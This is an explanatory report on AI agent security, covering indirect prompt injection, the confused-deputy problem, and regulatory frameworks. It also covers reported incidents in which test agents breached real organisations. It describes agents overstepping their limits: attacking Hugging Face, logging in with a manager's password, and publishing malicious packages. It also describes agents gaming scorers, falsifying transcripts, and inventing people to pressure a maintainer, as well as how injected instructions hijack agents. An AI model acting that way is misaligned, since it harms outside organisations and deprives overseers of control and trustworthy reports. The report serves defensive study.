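In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or file that an agent will later read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. NIST also calls this agent hijacking. The attacker needs no password or access to the victim's machines. If the agent reads incoming email, anyone who knows the address can attempt the attack.

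### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

Ordinary software once had a similar weakness. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as their name, and an attacker could type a piece of a command instead. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name.

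A language model has no second channel of this kind. The scaffolding joins the developer's instructions (s), the user's request (u) and the outside material the agent has fetched (d) into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes

p(next token | s, u, d)

Any part of the model's input can affect its output. The scaffolding puts markers around each part, and developers train models to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything in the material the agent reads, an approach called instruction hierarchy. This training makes the model less likely to obey instructions in that material, but the probability doesn't fall to zero, and nobody can work out from the weights how high it is for a message they haven't tried.

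Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction in outside material, because people ask agents to follow some of those instructions, such as the installation steps in a program's manual or a customer's emailed request. Whether the agent should follow a given instruction depends on what the user wanted, and users rarely spell that out.

A successful prompt injection can cause an agent to act, because the model's output may be a tool call that the scaffolding then runs.

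### One email, four steps

Anna asks her agent to go through the morning's mail and list the messages that need an answer. The agent can search her mailbox and read and send messages. One email is from a stranger, who has included a paragraph telling whoever processes the email to send a recent contract to an outside address.

Before the scaffolding copies the message into the model's input for the agent to read, a filter could scan it for text that looks like an instruction, and spotlighting could mark it as outside material. Both help, but an attacker can keep rewording the message until it gets through. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite research in which adaptive attacks easily beat defences reported to have an attack success rate of 0%.

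When the model then plans its next step, its training on whose instructions take priority either works or fails. A stronger measure is to redesign the agent so that one model writes the plan from Anna's request alone, before the agent opens any mail. A second model, which has no tools, then reads the messages and returns a summary. The stranger's paragraph can spoil the summary, but it can't add "send the contract" to the existing plan. This design makes the agent less flexible, because it can no longer add a step when a message really does call for one.

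If the planning goes wrong and the model writes a request to send the contract, ordinary software can still block it. Anna only asked for a list, so the scaffolding could have withheld the sending tool for this task, or allowed mail only to people she already writes to. It could also ask Anna to approve the message, but NIST warned in August 2026 that people who see constant requests start to approve them by reflex, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the agency's post. NIST gave the example of a "flight plan", in which someone approves a range of actions in advance and software stops the agent if it leaves that range.

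Once the agent has sent the email, the remaining controls can only limit the damage. A mail server could hold messages to new recipients for ten minutes so that Anna can cancel them, and she could revoke the agent's access when she notices. She may not notice, since the agent might report that three messages need an answer without mentioning the email it sent. The evidence therefore has to come from the mail server's log. An executive of the security firm Mitiga makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and advises companies to treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim.

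### The confused deputy

Programmers have known about the underlying problem for decades. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held the billing records, because it kept usage statistics there. A user who had no access to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

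A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority and has led it to do so. Nobody broke into Hardy's computer, and the permission check worked as designed. The check covered whether the compiler could write to the file but not on whose behalf it was writing, which was what mattered.

Anna's agent is in the same position. The stranger can't send mail from her account, but the agent can. A common first improvement is to give the agent its own identity, so that the logs distinguish its actions from Anna's. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, goes further in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). When an agent works for one person, he wants each request to carry both the agent's identity and the person's, and he wants the agent to do only what both are allowed to do.

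This rule prevents an agent from reaching files that Anna couldn't open. It doesn't protect the contract, because Anna and the agent are both allowed to send mail, so the stranger's request passes. Thakker acknowledges that two related measures, short-lived credentials and a proxy that supplies a password or key without showing it to the agent, also don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. He adds that a proxy which attaches credentials to every request is itself a confused deputy.

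Least privilege does help if the organisation applies it to the task and not just to the agent. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can reach several document stores. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need to read only a single dataset. It doesn't need to edit records or search the other stores, even though the specialist can do both. Likewise, Anna's agent needs to read only the morning's mail, and only until it has made a list.

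If Anna asks the agent to answer customers' questions, it has to read messages from strangers and email them back. Letting it reply only within the same conversation would stop it from sending the contract to a new address, but the customer who asked the question could be the attacker, so the agent would also have to lose access to the rest of the mailbox. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the dangerous combination is private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft but also makes the agent less useful, which is probably why many products keep all three.

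### How often hijacking works

The best measurements come from public competitions in which people try to attack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that tested agents based on 22 leading models. Nearly 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. They made 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of these, a little over 3%, led an agent to break its rules, for example by disclosing data or making a forbidden payment. The 3% figure combines results for attacks hidden in outside material and attacks typed directly into the chat, so it doesn't measure indirect injection alone.

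Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition on indirect injection alone. They work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the security company Gray Swan, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the US government office then called CAISI. Their 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, while doing a harmless task, the agent read text that the participant had written. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, then gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

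The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools were the easiest to hijack (4.8%), followed by those that use a screen (3.1%) and those that write code (2.5%). Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the individual scores are mostly of historical interest.

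The study's design made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew which action they had to cause. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have weakened them. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The scoring, by contrast, lowered the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's final answer met the other criteria in 23.7% of such cases, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. In the remaining cases, the model took the harmful action but its final answer failed at least one criterion, for instance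 by revealing the attack. These cases don't count towards the headline rate, although Anna's contract would still have left her mailbox.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and attackers' success was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), so waiting for a more capable model is a poor plan for organisations. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more, and training can improve. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

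The other is that attacks that work on one model often work on others. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack once and reuse it against many companies.

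### Why a rate of 1% is still a problem

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, 139 attempts give a better than even chance. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

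Real attempts aren't independent, however. In the competition's final results, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success regardless of the scenario, the probability of at least one success in a given scenario would be 1 − 0.995^324, or 80%. Attacks should then have succeeded in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Participants chose where to focus their attempts, which explains some of the difference, but some scenarios also seem to have been much harder than others.

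The formula can therefore overstate or understate the risk. A company whose agent resembles one of the 24 scenarios that held up might survive thousands of attempts. If its agent resembles one of the other 13, the average understates the danger, and the hundredth copy of a successful message will probably work as well as the first. The company usually can't tell which group its agent resembles. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

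Security against repeated manipulation attempts requires a different standard from the one for ordinary errors. A filing assistant that makes a mistake in 1% of cases may be acceptable, because the mistakes fall at random and most are harmless. An attacker, however, can deliberately target the cases where the assistant fails. A company that wants protection from such attacks needs some control that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, such as a mail server that blocks prohibited messages.

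### What the frameworks say about injection

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, describes the risk well. Its section on information security distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types instructions into the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker places them in data that the system is likely to retrieve. It adds that researchers have already used indirect injection to steal data and run malicious code.

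The Profile's suggested actions are much less detailed. They include red-teaming (tests in which people play the attacker) for prompt injection and other attacks, and regular checks that security measures still work. "Autonomous agents" also appear in a list of threats to assess. But as Nguyen and colleagues found, the Profile prescribes no engineering to reduce the risk, so it does not specify whether an agent that reads mail from strangers should also be able to send mail.

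An older NIST document, SP 800-53, comes closer. This catalogue of security controls for US federal information systems requires least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users". That phrase describes agents well, although it was written with ordinary programs in mind. The requirement is harder to apply to agents, because they choose their steps as they go. An administrator can list the access an accounts program needs, since it does the same job every day, but has to guess an agent's needs in advance or grant it too much access. Overlays that adapt the catalogue to agents could supply the missing detail.

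NIST seems to agree that the matter is unsettled. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) counts indirect prompt injection among the novel risks of putting a machine-learning model inside an agent, and cites the Profile as relevant guidance. It asks how mature the available controls are, how well undoing an agent's actions works in practice, and whether some existing cybersecurity practices might not suit agents at all.

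#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but its wording covers much of the problem. High-risk systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses. A stranger who hides instructions in a CV to make a recruitment agent rank them first is making such an attempt. It shouldn't matter that the text reached the model through a tool, because the article doesn't limit the route of an attack. It also separately calls for resilience to faults caused by a system's interaction with other systems.

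Article 15's general duty comes first, and the list of attacks that follows only says what a provider's technical measures must include, where appropriate. The list is therefore a weak argument that the duty excludes hijacked agents, even though no item clearly describes them. The closest item is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act describes as adversarial examples or model evasion. Those terms usually refer to things like a doctored image that a classifier misreads, whereas a hijacked agent correctly follows an instruction, but for the wrong person.

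Article 15 doesn't support a demand for any particular control. It asks for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and for solutions that suit the circumstances. If a provider argued for a filter and a well-trained model, and a regulator replied that the agent should never have had permission to send mail, the text would not settle the dispute. Article 15 also doesn't require providers to prevent every successful attack, which none could do for an agent that reads outside text and acts on it.

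Scope is the larger limitation. Anna's mail agent isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it, however much damage it could do. The article covers the recruitment agent, but only from December 2027. No authority has yet had occasion to enforce the article against a hijacked agent, and no court has confirmed the interpretation above.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the handling of prompt injection almost entirely to the organisation. None of its 38 controls is specifically about prompt injection. They cover matters such as testing a system before release, monitoring it in operation and deciding when to keep event logs. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A careful company would find indirect injection in its risk assessment and might well remove the sending tool, but a careless one could rate injection a low risk, accept it and still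 have the required paperwork. An auditor can challenge a risk assessment that makes no sense, but the standard sets no minimum requirements for agents that the auditor could cite.

#### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

The OWASP list for agentic applications is far more specific. Its first entry, agent goal hijack, covers instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. The second covers misuse of legitimate tools, and the third covers identity and privilege, including the confused deputy problem. Another entry covers poisoned memory. OWASP advises developers to treat all natural-language input as untrusted, keep tool permissions to the minimum and require human approval for actions with serious consequences. It also promotes "least agency", which goes beyond least privilege by limiting how much an agent may decide for itself. Anna's morning list could be produced without an agent, by a fixed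 program that fetches the mail and passes it to a model to summarise.

Prompt injection is also the first entry in OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, which states that it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists.

MITRE ATLAS helps a security team trace an attack from start to finish. It lists techniques for indirect prompt injection, for causing an agent to call a tool, and for getting data out through that tool, so the team can treat the theft of the contract as three steps and try to detect or block each one. Its mitigations include restricting tool calls once an agent has taken in untrusted data. This is one of the few measures in these documents that directly addresses the confused deputy, because it limits the agent's authority when someone else may be directing it.

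A developer who followed OWASP and ATLAS closely would have a much safer agent than one who followed the Profile or ISO/IEC 42001.

#### A definition that leaves hijacked agents out

The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 exclude actions caused by prompt injection from their definition of a "control incident". They define the term as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks its operator's rules, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count an action as instructed if an adversary asked for it.

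The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls this a blind spot, which is a little harsh. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, a hijacking can still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the least-privilege access and strict network limits that the agencies recommend would contain a hijacked agent as well as a disobedient one. His criticism applies more to companies that use agents. When an agent sends a contract to a stranger, the company knows what happened but not yet why, so a definition that depends on the cause is hard to apply in the first hour, when people need to know which procedure to follow. He also notes that the practices list the model, its scaffolding, the host computer and the network as places to monitor, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

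### NIST's ten identity tenets

NIST's most direct response to the confused deputy problem so far is a set of ten design tenets. Booth (2026) presented them on 27 October, with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The tenets are part of a project that began in February with NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 responses. The project mainly adapts existing identity standards to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

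According to Biometric Update's summary of the tenets, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. People should intervene when the stakes are higher. The rules on what an agent may do should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

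NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions together, and Anna's agent shows why. Delegation attaches her request to the agent's access, so the mail server can identify that the agent is making a list for her. Least privilege limits the agent to reading the morning's mail. Policy separation keeps this rule outside the model, where the stranger's paragraph can't change it. With deterministic access decisions, ordinary code applies the rule the same way each time, so the mail server refuses every request to send mail, even though the model might resist the stranger only 99.5% of the time.

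The tenets address the attack much better than a general call for secure and resilient AI. NIST's reasoning is that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and the competition results support it. But the tenets still provide no way to tell whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. If Anna has asked the agent to reply to customers, it is permitted to send replies, but an attacker may still control their contents.

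NIST also acknowledges that present standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Some existing standards provide part of the answer. OAuth 2.0, which is widely used, lets one program act in another on a user's behalf without knowing the user's password. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express narrow permissions, such as a single payment to a named account, and Transaction Tokens can carry the context of the original request through a chain of services. @IT reports that NIST's August post mentions both, and that NIST thinks the discussion of how to tell people from agents in consumer services is at an early stage.

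The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members write identity standards, similarly argued in its reply to NIST that agents need fine-grained answers from identity and access management systems, which are still maturing. Agents also differ from the people and programs these systems were built for. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that there is no standard process for issuing credentials to agents, that agents can exist for seconds and be copied in large numbers, and that an agent's abilities can grow while its permissions stay the same.

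The tenets appear in a blog post and are not binding. NIST plans to hold demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example systems that organisations can copy.

### Which gap remains

NIST's guidance and the security catalogues both address indirect prompt injection. The frameworks that organisations are most likely to claim they follow either barely mention it or include it, unnamed, in a general duty. The catalogues have better controls but can't make anyone adopt them.

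No known method makes a model reliably ignore instructions in the text it reads. But an organisation can already greatly reduce the risk by deciding, for each task, whether an agent needs private data, outside material and a way to send information out, and by having ordinary software enforce the decision. A framework could require that decision in a few sentences, but none of the Profile, Article 15 or ISO/IEC 42001 explicitly does.

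The remedy is weaker for an agent that needs all three. The organisation can narrow each permission, ask for approval of the most serious actions and keep independent logs, but some attacks will still get through. Someone then has to decide whether the agent is worth the remaining risk, and a framework can at least make sure that a named person does so before the agent is connected to the mailbox.

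## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm when nobody has tampered with its instructions. Overreach is harmful action that neither the operator nor an attacker asked for, and that exceeds the limits the operator set or plainly assumed. Suppose a company tells an agent to get a supplier's invoice paid by Friday. The payment needs approval from a manager who is on holiday. The agent finds her password in an old email, logs in as her and approves the payment. The supplier is paid the correct amount, but the agent has bypassed the check that protects the company from fraud.

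The same agent could cause harm in other ways:

| Type of failure | Who wanted the harmful action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user or operator | A clerk tells the agent to pay a fake supplier that he owns |
| Hijacking | An outsider | Hidden text in the invoice tells the agent to pay a different account |
| Ordinary error | Nobody; the agent fails at a step it was allowed to take | The agent pays £1,900 when the invoice was for £1,090 |
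| Overreach | Nobody; the agent takes a step it was not allowed to take | The agent approves the payment with the manager's password |

Prompt injection, ordinary errors and overreach need different remedies. A filter for injected instructions won't stop overreach, because overreach happens without them. Making the agent more capable reduces ordinary errors but may make overreach worse, since the agent also gets better at finding passwords.

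### How a legitimate task leads to harm

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they measure something close to it. A programmer who wants working software might score an agent by the share of tests the software passes. The agent could then get a perfect score by deleting the failing tests. This is an example of specification gaming, in which an agent meets the measured goal in a way the designer did not want.

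Wider access makes it more likely. Let R be the score and U the real value of the result to the designer, and let A be the set of actions the agent can take. The designer chose R because it roughly agrees with U for the actions they had in mind. If the agent gets more access, A grows into a larger set A′, and

max R over A′ ≥ max R over A

because every old action is still available. Nothing similar holds for U. The action with the highest score may now be one the designer never considered, where the score is high and the result is bad. An agent that can edit only the program has to fix it, while an agent that can also edit the tests has a shortcut. Real agents don't search through every possible action, so the formula describes a pressure on their behaviour and doesn't predict what any one agent will do.

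The pressure on an agent to exceed its task is greatest when the task is impossible, because every permitted action fails and any trick that fools the scorer earns a higher score.

Training can strengthen an agent's habit of exceeding its task, because a high score changes the model's weights in the same way whether the agent solved the problem or tricked the scoring program. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

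Some overreach involves no gaming. The invoice agent achieved exactly what the company wanted, by a route the company would have forbidden.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

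The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents took part in the exchange.

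Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also reached credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

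Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR's later investigation suggests that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible exercises, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't get them in. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they held back from relying on this because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the simpler cheat would have succeeded.

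METR's account has limits. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. The counts are therefore estimates, but OpenAI confirms that its models carried out the intrusion.

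OpenAI had warnings before the July attack. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet, according to The Next Web. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

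### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. The models had been asked to break into fictional companies and told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

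In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it didn't stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

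Nobody recognised the breaches when they happened. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them only when it began its review on 23 July. By the time of its report, it had managed to reach two organisations, and neither had detected anything.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. This view is reasonable where a model believed the false statement about its surroundings. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, even though the model reasoned in two of its runs that the real company must be part of the exercise.

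### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, disclosed a similar episode in its *Incident Report*. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. However, the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, so the 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would overreach in a fresh test.

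In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the attempts.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't have to break out of their test environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But other agents overreached even when they had the instructions they needed, so apparently impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

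### What these tests say about normal use

To find out what their models could do at full strength, all three organisations switched off or reduced safeguards that normally apply to the public versions. They also told the agents to attack something. For an agent told to break into computers, breaking into the wrong one is a much smaller departure from its task than it would be for an agent that pays invoices.

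The rates also differ, with AISI's 8% almost 2,000 times Anthropic's one in 23,500. The two organisations set different tasks and gave their agents different access, so neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent in an office would overreach. Some of the agents also believed they were in a simulation. An agent doing real work has less reason to believe that, which could make it more careful.

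OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic says that its own safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both claims are plausible, but each company is assessing its own product, and the claims are about hacking. A safeguard designed to detect cyberattacks might not flag an invoice agent that logs in with a valid password.

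AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic missed its own cases for up to three months, and the victims it contacted had missed them too. The tests show that present models can overreach without an attacker. They also show some conditions that encourage overreach, such as a task with no permitted solution, which can easily arise in an ordinary workplace.

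### What older frameworks assume

Most security frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy, focus on adversaries. OWASP's list for agents is a partial exception, because its last entry, on rogue agents, includes agents that depart from their authorised scope.

Security frameworks can still help when there is no attacker. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, whatever its reasons. If the invoice agent had been unable to read the manager's old mail, it couldn't have logged in as her. But measures that look for a hostile person or a malicious message fail in these cases.

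NIST seems to accept that its incident-response guidance, SP 800-61, should cover more than new kinds of attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise the guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

Management frameworks start from a system's intended use. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control to make sure that people use an AI system as intended, but the invoice agent's users were already doing so. The AI RMF comes closer, with a subcategory that calls for ways to override or switch off systems whose outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". This covers overreach once somebody has noticed it, but the organisation has to work out the methods itself, as with injection.

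The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks during intended use. After the summer of 2026, a provider would struggle to argue that overreach was unforeseeable. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the unreleased models in these cases were at that stage. European rules do address the risk for the largest developers, since the EU Code of Practice names loss of control as a systemic risk that its signatories must assess.

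Governments had also identified this risk. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued guidance on AI agents on 30 April 2026. The guidance listed "behavior risks" as one of five categories. About four weeks later, the OpenAI team noticed its models reaching the internet.

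### The October 2026 practices

The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 are the first of these documents to make overreach their main subject. They define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that breaks explicit or implicit rules that set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The definition covers actions inside the organisation as well as actions that affect outsiders.

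The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised use of physical machinery, so the invoice agent's approval would probably count.

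The word "implicit" matters for Anthropic's cases because the instructions set no explicit limits on where the models could look for the flag, but did describe a simulation, which implies that real companies were outside the task. The agencies also mention agents that exploit a misconfiguration introduced by human error, which fits what happened.

A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. The agencies want organisations to define criteria for incidents and near-misses and score their severity, but they leave a common severity scale for future work.

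The ten practices follow the stages of an incident. The examples here come from the document and from National Law Review's summary of it.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Limit agents' access, network connections and communication with each other; assess the risk before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protection of the monitors | Watch the agent's reasoning, its scaffolding, the computer and the network; keep logs out of the agent's reach |
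| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserve weights and logs; stop the agent automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before a restart | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Share timelines, transcripts and lessons |

Several of these recommendations are much more specific than anything in the AI RMF. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to test their controls with that in mind. They also recommend that recovery from an incident during training shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect. For example, a developer that penalised only the cheating it could see might teach a model to hide its cheating.

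The document is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA's description is narrower, referring particularly to "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but the agencies did not write them with a firm using an agent to handle invoices in mind.

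### What the practices would have changed

The practices would most clearly have prevented Anthropic's breaches. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network connections and a test of the controls before use. Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed that the environment was closed, so a written rule alone would have achieved little, but a single attempt to connect to the internet from inside would have revealed the mistake. Even without that test, live monitoring could have cut the delay in detecting the breaches from months to perhaps hours. Anthropic's actions in July could only record the breaches and help the victims repair the damage.

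The practices would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face as well if OpenAI had followed them from May, though capable agents might have found another way out. Exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet meets the definition of a control incident, so OpenAI would have shut down the agents involved, paused similar ones and restarted only after verifying its containment. Limits on communication between agents would also have helped, since METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone.

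But OpenAI's monitoring in June did raise an alert, and the staff on call saw it and let the evaluation continue. The practices call for clear criteria and severity scores, which would have made that decision harder to justify, but OpenAI would have written the criteria itself. OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Clearer instructions would have helped less. The agencies recommend telling agents the limits of their task, which might have helped in Anthropic's case. But METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

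AISI's case is the hardest to judge. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted connections "where possible", and AISI had a reason to allow more. Even a fairly strict list might have included GitHub, where many programmers publish their tools and where the agent tried to plant its code. The recommended practices would more likely have shortened the episode than prevented it, because monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged the behaviour as it began instead of three days later. AISI's shutdown within an hour of the alert was close to what the agencies recommend.

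The agencies wrote the practices after all three disclosures, so they fit these cases, as expected, but nobody has yet shown that they work on a new one. They are also mostly about containment, and none of the ten headings covers whether a task can be solved or whether its scoring rewards cheating. AISI has decided to check in future that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. A company that gives an agent a Friday deadline could take the same easy precaution by telling the agent what to do when the manager is away.

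## Tampering with models, software and tools before use

An agent with narrow permissions and a sensible task can still do harm if someone altered one of its parts before a company installed it. Suppose a small insurer wants an agent to sort claims letters and reply to the simple ones. Its staff write almost none of the system themselves. They download a free model that a stranger has fine-tuned (trained further) on insurance documents, run it with an open-source library and connect it to a ready-made tool for sending email.

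*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) divides the AI supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure. It includes everything that influences the system's output, even documents and web pages the system looks up while running. Most component lists cover less, which becomes a problem with agents.

### From the developer to the insurer

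| Component | What it is | What tampering could change |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The numbers that the original training produced | The model's behaviour, including a backdoor |
| Fine-tuned or compressed version | A copy that someone else has trained further or made smaller | The same, and the safety training may disappear |
| File format | The way the weights are packed into a file | Code may run when someone opens the file |
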